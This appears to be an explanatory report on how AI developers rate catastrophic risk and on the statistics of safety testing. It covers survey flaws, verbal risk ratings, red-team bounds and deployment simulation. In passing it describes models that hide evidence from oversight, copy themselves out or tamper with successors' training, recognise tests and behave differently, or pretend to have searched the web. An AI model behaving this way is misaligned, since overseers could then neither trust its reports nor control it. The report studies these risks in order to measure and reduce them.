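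The same employees estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. The threshold is also a doubling, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, progress amounts to a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Twice as much work from researchers would not necessarily produce that, since experiments also need computing power.

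Anthropic had already admitted some discomfort with this kind of evidence on 10 February, when it wrote that Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage, although its rules required one only if the model had crossed the threshold. This precaution took little effort and did not depend on the survey being right.

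### METR's review

Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including the survey questions, and asked it to review the argument about automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low but concludes that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it.

METR's most important finding is that employees could choose no answer lower than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not support a rating of "very low".

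The result was also not unanimous at first, as five of the 16 employees chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with employees who had given the reassuring answer, so any who had also misread the question would have gone unnoticed.

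One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 employees saw less than a 50% chance after follow-up and one gave no answer. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was sceptical of such surveys in any case, because its own experiments had shown that software developers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

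The argument would have had gaps even if the survey had been perfect. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. So although METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, it was uncertain whether that was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

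METR still accepted the rating because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. The public had also used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 10% chance that the model could do this, and an 80% chance that someone would have reported it by April if it could. If false reports are impossible, the lack of reports lowers the probability to 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. But nobody had this evidence when Anthropic released the model, so even if the rating was correct, that does not show that the report's argument was good enough to base a decision on at the time.

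METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording that either included an answer option such as "<1% chance" or let respondents enter any percentage. It also suggested directly tracking signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time.

The review also had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and METR reports that nothing was redacted. METR delivered its final versions on 27 April, after Anthropic had published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Outside reviewers can find flaws that a company missed, but possibly too late to affect the decision about the model under review.

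### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that a misaligned model contributes to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". (A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.) The February report used almost the same words. In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

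In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page document, the blogger thezvi explains that Anthropic's individual claims pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Axios and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* report that cybersecurity incidents contributed to the new rating, and that the discovery of a long gap in a safeguard led Anthropic to revise another of its February verdicts.

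Raising a rating because of uncertainty follows from the two-term formula for a mistaken argument. In an invented example, "very low" means a yearly risk below 10⁻⁴ and "low" means between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The risk is 5 × 10⁻⁵ if the safety argument is right and 10⁻² if it is wrong. With 99.9% confidence in the argument, the total risk is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, or "very low". With 95% confidence, the total is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, or "low", even though the risk if the argument is right is still 5 × 10⁻⁵.

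### A formula filled in with words

The August report includes a formal model of misalignment risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs it. Anthropic first separates misalignment that arises by itself from misalignment that someone creates deliberately. For the first type, it considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or tampering with the training of its successors. It then divides the risk from these routes into three kinds and calculates each as a product:

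**risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that is not prevented**

The ratings for the terms are words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low (for probability and harm together) | | Low |

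The structure helps a critic see which claim to challenge, but verbal ratings cannot be multiplied into a precise estimate. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low terms can be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

The missing rating could also be the one that matters most. If known misalignment is certain to occur, does 1% as much harm as a full catastrophe and gets past the safeguards 1% of the time, its expected harm is 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of a full catastrophe. Unknown misalignment across many situations might have a probability of only 0.1%, but if it would cause a full catastrophe and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm, its expected harm is 0.001 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.0003. In this example, the kind with the "very low" probability adds three times as much expected harm as the kind that Anthropic has already observed.

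Most of the claims also assume that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Anthropic often argues that it would have seen evidence of a problem if there were one, but that works only if a model can't hide the evidence. As thezvi reports, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. The terms in the formula could therefore all be too low at once, and multiplying them as if they were independent would understate the risk.

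Some checks are possible even when risk is rated in words. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately created misalignment, one part of the total risk, as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, the overall rating could not have been "very low" whatever the other claims showed.

### Criticism of the August report

Anthropic thought of the eight routes to catastrophe itself and argues that it has a strong case against each. thezvi objects that this is little evidence about the routes it did not think of. Anthropic had designed its defences with these eight in mind, so success against them is like a good mark on an exam whose questions the student has already seen. He also doubts that Anthropic could prevent much of the harm from misalignment it had failed to detect. However, he found the report more informative than he had expected and, because of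 the uncertainty, agreed with the "low" rating.

The August and February ratings are hard to compare because the definition of the threat changed. The February definition included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations, but according to thezvi, the August version leaves them out. Anthropic therefore gave a higher rating to a narrower threat, which suggests that its concern grew by more than the step from "very low" to "low" implies.

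The rating for automated research is also difficult to follow. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that it stayed at "low", but with less conviction, because the best tests no longer distinguish between models. But Anthropic's rating in February was "very low". Even an attentive reader can lose track of whether a rating has changed when the levels are this close together.

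thezvi reports two measurements that give different impressions of an unreleased model called Model 2. On an index of general capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. If the second measurement is closer to the truth, a general index could miss progress in the skill that matters for this threat.

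Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, but Axios reports that the company is not slowing its AI development overall. thezvi suggests several possible reasons for keeping the model internal, including that it is dangerous to others or specialised for Anthropic's own work, so the decision is not clear evidence that the higher risk rating changed what the company did. Anthropic also did not need outside approval for the rating. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, but according to thezvi it did not request one for this report.

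### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI kept its capability thresholds and, as a precaution, treated two models as "High" capability without definitive evidence that they had reached that threshold. In July 2025, it did this for the biological and chemical capability of ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In February 2026, it did the same for the cybersecurity capability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

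The phrase "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used about Astra in August, is true whether the probability is 1% or 60%. Whether it is enough to justify a precaution depends on the cost:

**break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent if the model has the capability**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stricter safeguards cost $5 million a year and would prevent $500 million in expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth adding if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%, so a developer that seriously suspects the capability does not need a precise estimate. If withholding the model would prevent the same harm but cost $200 million, the break-even probability is 40%. Withholding is then justified at 60% but not at 10%, so a finding that the developer "cannot rule out" the capability is not enough to justify it.

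OpenAI kept testing Astra after its doubt of 7 August and designated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September. Treating the initial doubt as a formality would have been a mistake in this case, but one case does not show how often such doubts prove justified.

Once a company has designated a model "High" as a precaution and added the safeguards, it has little reason to find out whether the model needed them. This is reasonable for a single release, but the company does not build up a record of how often its suspicions were right, which it needs to estimate how likely the next suspicion is to be right.

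### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. It also uses early-warning tests with an alert threshold, intended to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. The company is meant to prepare when a model triggers an alert, though the model may not yet be dangerous.

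With an alert threshold below the critical level, developers only have to judge whether a model is getting close to the line, which is easier than judging whether it has crossed it. The threshold has to be low enough to allow for both progress between tests and errors in the tests. Suppose that a capability doubles every four months and the company tests every six months. The capability then grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests, so the alert should come at about 35% of the critical level. If the tests also find only half of what a model can do, the alert should come at about 18%. In either case, a threshold at half the critical level could give the warning too late.

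The company therefore needs to know how fast the capability is growing and how much its tests miss. Anthropic's sixfold buffer required similar knowledge, which Anthropic could not supply with confidence.

### Words or numbers

None of these three approaches gives outsiders a probability of harm, or even a range:

| Developer | How it states its conclusion | How it states its doubt |
|---|---|---|
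| Anthropic, before version 3 | Whether a model has crossed a threshold | The threshold is not ruled out |
| Anthropic, under version 3 | A rating for each threat, such as "very low" | Phrases such as "with substantial uncertainty", or a higher rating |
| OpenAI | A level, such as "High" or "Critical" | "Cannot rule out", or a precautionary designation |
| Google DeepMind | Whether a model has reached a critical capability level | An alert before the critical level |

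There is a reasonable case for rating risk in words rather than numbers. If a company's own experts can't agree on a likelihood, a figure such as 0.03% would suggest knowledge that nobody has. A rating in words can still show that the risk has risen, as Anthropic's did in August. It also lets readers concentrate on the argument. METR found serious flaws in Anthropic's argument without a number from the company.

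Numerical risk estimates may also be hard to check against events. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that none will happen in ten years, and at 1 in 100 the chance is still about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which estimate was right.

The main advantage of using numbers is that people can see disagreements and inconsistencies before anything happens. With words alone, nobody can add up several "low" risks, compare Anthropic's "low" with another company's, or tell whether the total is within a limit. In the survey of employees, the answers behind a rating of "very low" were consistent with any probability up to 50%.

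A developer could keep terms such as "low" and "very low" but publish a probability range for each. "Low" could mean between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, for example. The ranges could be wide, and the developer could say when its experts disagreed about which one applied. Readers would then know what a change from "very low" to "low" meant, and a reviewer could ask whether the evidence supports the range. The developer would have to state what it believes, though its estimate could still be wrong.

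It would help even more if developers gave numbers for the facts a rating depends on, such as the share of conversations a classifier screens or the time it takes to detect an attack. Outsiders can check these without waiting for a catastrophe. Anthropic revised its February verdict on known weapons after learning that a safeguard had not covered everything it was supposed to. An auditor could have discovered that in February by comparing the stated coverage with the company's records.

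## What further testing can settle before release

An auditor can learn from a company's records how many conversations a safeguard screened. To learn how often the safeguard fails, the developer has to attack it, and the best possible result is a series of tests in which nothing gets through. That result doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. How low a rate it supports depends on the number of tests, whether they are independent and how closely they resemble real attacks. (Numbers in this section that do not come from a named source are invented.)

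### When no test finds a failure

If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A bound of one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all of them has a 95% bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

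A Bayesian analyst can start from a beta distribution, the family of curves that also described beliefs about the trick coin. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like failures and successes that the analyst has already seen. After *n* clean tests, *b* grows to *b* + *n*, and the expected failure rate is:

***a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)**

If every failure rate is considered equally likely before testing (*a* = *b* = 1), 3,000 clean tests give an expected failure rate of about 0.00033 and a 95% upper credible bound of about 0.001, the same as the confidence bound. With *a* = *b* = ½, another common starting point, the credible bound is about 0.00064. Starting from equally likely rates, there is only a 50% chance that another 3,000 attempts would all be clean, and a 9% chance that another 30,000 would be. A developer that expects many more attacks than it ran tests should therefore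 expect some to succeed.

An assessor may be unable to justify a full probability distribution over failure rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires probabilities for only a few ranges of failure rates. Suppose she is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and has no view on how bad it is otherwise. Before testing, she can count on only an 81% chance that the next 1,000 attempts have no failures. After 3,000 clean tests, the paper's formula raises this to about 89%. More clean tests would keep raising it, but never above about 90%, because her stated beliefs allow the true rate to be exactly 1 in 10,000.

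### What counts as one test

Testers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

**effective number of tests = number of tests ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]**

Here *m* is the number of requests in each family of similar requests, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated. If 3,000 requests come in families of 25 and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 880 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.0010 to 0.0034. The correction is approximate. Similarly, an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one test. A second test requires someone to start over without knowing what the first expert learned.

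Developers' published results rarely allow this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results in developers' documents. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic figure was a count of tasks, each tried 30 times, and a Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 tries, depending on difficulty. None of these counts is a number of independent tests. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of harmful outputs and tests.

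Testers can also run each request too few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with three samples per request, in which 81.7% of request-model pairs showed no failure. But three samples without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the request produces a failure at most 63% of the time.

### Attacks outside the tests

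The bound applies only to the mixture of attacks that the testers sampled. Suppose 1% of real attacks are of a kind that the tests never include, and all of these might succeed. The bound on the overall failure rate is then:

**0.99 × (bound from the tests) + 0.01 × 1**

| Clean tests | Bound for the kinds of attack tested | Bound for all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |
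| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

No number of further tests of the same kind can bring the overall bound below 0.01. But if someone identifies the missing kind of attack, 300 clean tests of that kind lower its own bound to about 1%. Together with the original 3,000 tests, they reduce the overall bound from 0.011 to about 0.0011, whereas 27,000 more of the old tests would have reduced it only to 0.0101. (Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold.)

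The developer also has to estimate the share of attacks that its tests miss, and clean tests provide no information about this. Kaur compared the wording of two public lists of harmful requests with that of 9,089 real user requests. Requests on the lists were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. The lists therefore do not represent ordinary use, but Kaur could not measure how well they represent real attacks because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than making the lists longer.

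### When more clean tests lower confidence

A long clean run can also indicate a problem with the tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who thinks the results may not be independent. Its model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so 100,000 clean tests provide no more information than one. In practice, all the test cases might be easy, or the scoring program might miss failures.

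In the paper's main example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵. She wants to know how confident she can be, after a series of failure-free tests, that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴. Under conservative Bayesian inference, her confidence first rises and then falls as these tests accumulate.

In a simplified calculation, the least favourable prior puts 75% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the remaining 25% just above 10⁻⁴. Suppose 1 percentage point of that 25% covers the case in which all results are the same.

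| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with the 1% doubt | With the 1% doubt, if the 75% is for a system with no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% | 79% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Almost 100% | 34% | 98.7% |

At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, 300,000 independent tests should produce about three failures, and only 5% of such series would be clean, with no failures at all. A test that cannot detect failures gives a clean series almost every time. So as a clean series gets longer, it becomes more likely that the test cannot detect failures, relative to the system having a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. A system with no faults would also give a clean series every time, which is why confidence does not fall in the last column. Salako and Zhao think a simple reactor protection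 system might be free of faults, but not the machine-learning software in a self-driving car. An AI model's safeguards are more like the car's software.

The fall in confidence depends on the pessimistic prior, which gives no weight to failure rates far below 10⁻⁵. An assessor who can justify giving them some weight will see a smaller fall. But even a slight doubt about independence can matter long before confidence starts to fall. In another of their examples, 100,000 clean tests support a 99% bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the tests are independent. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to the results being positively correlated, the bound is 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher.

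Salako and Zhao also find that a few failures can help, because a failure followed by many successes rules out the case in which every result is the same. The assessor then needs many more tests without a failure, but her confidence can eventually approach 100%. A developer can get some of this benefit without waiting for a real failure by adding known harmful answers to the test results and checking whether the scoring program flags them.

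### What a test is worth

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it brings a benefit of 5 but also causes a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Releasing it without another test has an expected value of 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5, so the developer holds it back and gets 0. Release becomes worthwhile only if a test result lowers the probability of danger below 5%.

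A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones would change the decision. The probability that the model is safe and passes is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the probability that it is dangerous and passes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the developer releases the model only if it passes, the expected value is 0.875 × 5 − 0.02 × 100, or about 2.4. The test is therefore worth about 2.4, and the developer should not run it if the expense and any delay together outweigh that.

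| Test | Probability of danger after a pass | Expected value of releasing after a pass | Worth of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 40%, with 5% false alarms | 6.6% | −1.4 | 0 |
| Two such tests with independent errors, both passed | 4.2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Catches 80%, with 5% false alarms | 2.3% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Perfect | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The test that catches 40% of dangerous models is worth nothing, because the developer would hold the model back whether it passed or failed. With 5% false alarms, a test has to catch more than 55% of dangerous models to be worth anything. Two 40% tests can be useful together only if they tend to miss different models. If the starting probability that the model is dangerous were 2% instead of 10%, the developer would release it without a test, and a single 40% test would be worth about 0.5 because a fail would stop the release.

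The false alarm rate is as important as the catch rate. An attack that works against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones provides no information when it fails. Kaur compares this with an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 and a safe one to 1 in 2,000, a tester using a fixed list of requests would need about 4,400 requests with no harmful answers to lower the odds as much.

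These success rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure its own. It can estimate how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous models by running it on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. A good result on the reference model would still be misleading if the new model recognises the test and behaves differently.

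### Late warnings

Testing can also fail because the developer builds the wrong tests for the models that come next. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this with a formal model. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate for an AI system. A function *r*(*u*) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level *u*. If the system's true level is *T*, the chance that the estimate is no higher than *y* is:

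**P(estimate ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *T***

Tests that are more sensitive between *y* and *T* are less likely to miss everything in that range. The tests can fail in two ways. The estimate can be too low, or the developer can find out late that a system has crossed a danger threshold.

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, in an illustration where danger rises by one level per period and the threshold is at level 5. On average, the more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 periods and the less sensitive tests after 1.5. The less sensitive tests have just under a 10% chance of not detecting it before danger reaches the top of the scale.

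Bova and colleagues then assume that both sets of tests become much less sensitive above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder ones. Under this assumption, the chance of never detecting that a system has crossed the threshold is about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the others. If the threshold is also above the level where sensitivity drops, the chance is over 80% with either set. If the developer instead tests only for the most severe dangers, it greatly underestimates how dangerous systems below the threshold are and has little warning before one crosses it. They therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level of danger and tests of more severe capabilities.

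Bova and colleagues chose the numbers in their model for illustration, and the model leaves out false alarms and assumes that all dangers fit on one scale. Developers cannot use it to predict how late their own warnings will be. They can use it to recognize a mistake to check for, which is having sensitive tests up to a threshold and few above it. Bova and colleagues expect competition to make this mistake more likely, since rapid progress leaves less time to build harder tests.

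### Estimating failures too rare to see

A model that refuses a request once may still comply if someone asks often enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

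Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, draw answers from the altered model, and correct for the change:

**estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model]**

Suppose half of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues report that this method, importance sampling, matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

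The result for one request is a poor guide to similar requests. When the researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from about one in a million to 19%. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, and the researchers tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw only from the original model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort to the partly written answers that seem most likely to become harmful.

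A developer also needs to estimate the risk from requests it has not tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolating from the riskiest requests in a small sample. For each request, they estimate the probability *Q* of a harmful answer. They found that −log *Q* for the riskiest request tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, −log *Q* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is then about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

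The researchers, most of them from Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. But 34% of the forecasts were too low, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. To save computing power, most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

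Jones and colleagues assume that the requests after release will resemble the sample. Their forecast therefore extends a test's results to a larger number of similar attacks. It does not lift the 1% limit in the earlier example, because the sample also lacks the missing kind of attack.

### Rehearsing the release

Developers can use real conversations to test how a model behaves in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between OpenAI's users and an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a new one. They counted how often the new replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour and compared these predicted rates with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

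For categories whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of the cases that could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, while the usual test was right in 54%. The simulation predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, but the results did not support this.

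The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They found that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed one suspected cause.

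Simulation also reduces the doubt that arises when models can recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Simulations based on past conversations are weakest for rare catastrophes. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Past conversations also cannot show what people will try once a new model can do more.

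### Which test for which doubt

| Doubt | Test that can reduce it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The clean results were luck | More independent tests of the same kind | Attacks of other kinds |
| Harmful answers are too rare to appear | Importance sampling, or the forecasts of Jones and colleagues | Requests unlike those in the sample |
| The tests leave out a kind of attack | New testers who choose their own methods, then a few hundred tests of whatever they find | Kinds of attack that nobody has found |
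| The tests cannot detect failures | Known harmful answers added to the results, or a reference model that has the capability | Whether the new model behaves like the reference |
| The model recognises the tests | Replies to real past conversations | Behaviour in new kinds of use |
| The next model will exceed the tests | Harder tests, above the danger threshold as well as below it | How quickly danger will rise |

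A developer choosing between these tests should start with the doubt that could change its decision. In the value-of-information example, this might mean replacing the test that catches 40% of dangerous models, even if that test is easy to repeat. For very rare failures, passing a fixed list of tests may not be enough at any practical scale. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests, finding no failures cannot even halve the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 200,000. The developer then needs attacks that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, or other evidence, such as what happens when people use the system.

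## What safe operation adds, and when a change weakens it

Once a developer releases a model, real attackers can try methods that no tester thought of. If the model then goes a year without contributing to harm, the developer has some reason to lower its estimate of the risk. How much lower depends on how many opportunities for harm there were, whether the developer would have noticed a failure, and how far the system has changed since. Most of the mathematics comes from work on nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars. (Numbers in this section that do not come from a named source are invented or calculated from the formulas.)

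### Updating the bound after safe use

Before anyone uses a system, the two-term bound limits the expected risk of the next demand. It applies to an assessor with confidence pL that the failure probability is at most qL, who allows for a higher value in case that claim is false. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how to update the bound after *n* demands without a failure.

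Conservative Bayesian inference starts by finding the least favourable prior that fits her beliefs. If the claim is true, the failure probability is between 0 and qL. A value closer to qL makes failure on the next demand more likely. It also makes a clean record slightly less likely if the claim is true, so seeing one leaves more weight on the possibility that the claim is false. Both effects raise the expected risk, so the least favourable value is qL.

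If the claim is false, the failure probability has some higher value *z*, and the two effects oppose each other. A higher *z* makes the next demand riskier, but a system with a very high *z* would probably have failed already. The least favourable *z* is therefore high enough to matter and low enough to be compatible with the clean record. The 2011 paper proves that a single value of *z* is worse than any mixture of values. Bayes' rule then gives:

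**expected risk = [pL·qL·(1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL)·z·(1 − z)ⁿ] ÷ [pL·(1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL)·(1 − z)ⁿ]**

The denominator is the overall probability of *n* clean demands. The new bound is the expression's largest value over all *z* above qL. At that maximum, *z* exceeds the bound by (1 − *z*) ÷ *n*, or roughly 1 ÷ *n*.

In their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. After 1,000 clean demands, the least favourable *z* is about 0.00109. A system that meets the claim would get through 1,000 demands with a probability of at least 99%, and a system with that *z* would do so with a probability of about 33.5%. The bound is therefore:

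**(0.8 × 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 0.335 × 0.00109) ÷ (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.335) ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁵**

This agrees with the published figure of about 10⁻⁴. The table follows the same assessor from the first demand to the 100,000th. In the last column, she is also certain of a fallback claim, that the failure probability is at most 10⁻³ even if her main claim is false.

| Clean demands | Least favourable *z* | Bound on expected risk | Bound with the fallback claim |
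|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 0.098 | 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 0.011 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The fallback claim makes a large difference at the start but none after about 1,000 demands, because that many demands without a failure already make failure probabilities above 10⁻³ hard to believe. Strigini describes this effect in his 2025 slides.

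### Why progress is slow

After the first few demands, more operation without failure hardly changes the assessor's confidence in the main claim. Under the least favourable prior, that confidence is about 92% whether the system has handled 10 demands without failure or 100,000. More operation does limit how bad the system could still be if the claim is false. A system with a 1-in-100 chance of failing on each demand would almost never get through 1,000 demands without a failure, but one with a 1-in-1,000 chance would do so about 37% of the time. To rule out a failure probability ten times lower, the assessor needs about ten times as many failure-free demands.

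The early demands are therefore the most informative. The first 1,000 lower the bound by a factor of about 2,000, the next 9,000 by a factor of five, and the next 90,000 by less than half. The bound never falls below 10⁻⁵, because the assessor has not ruled out a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁵.

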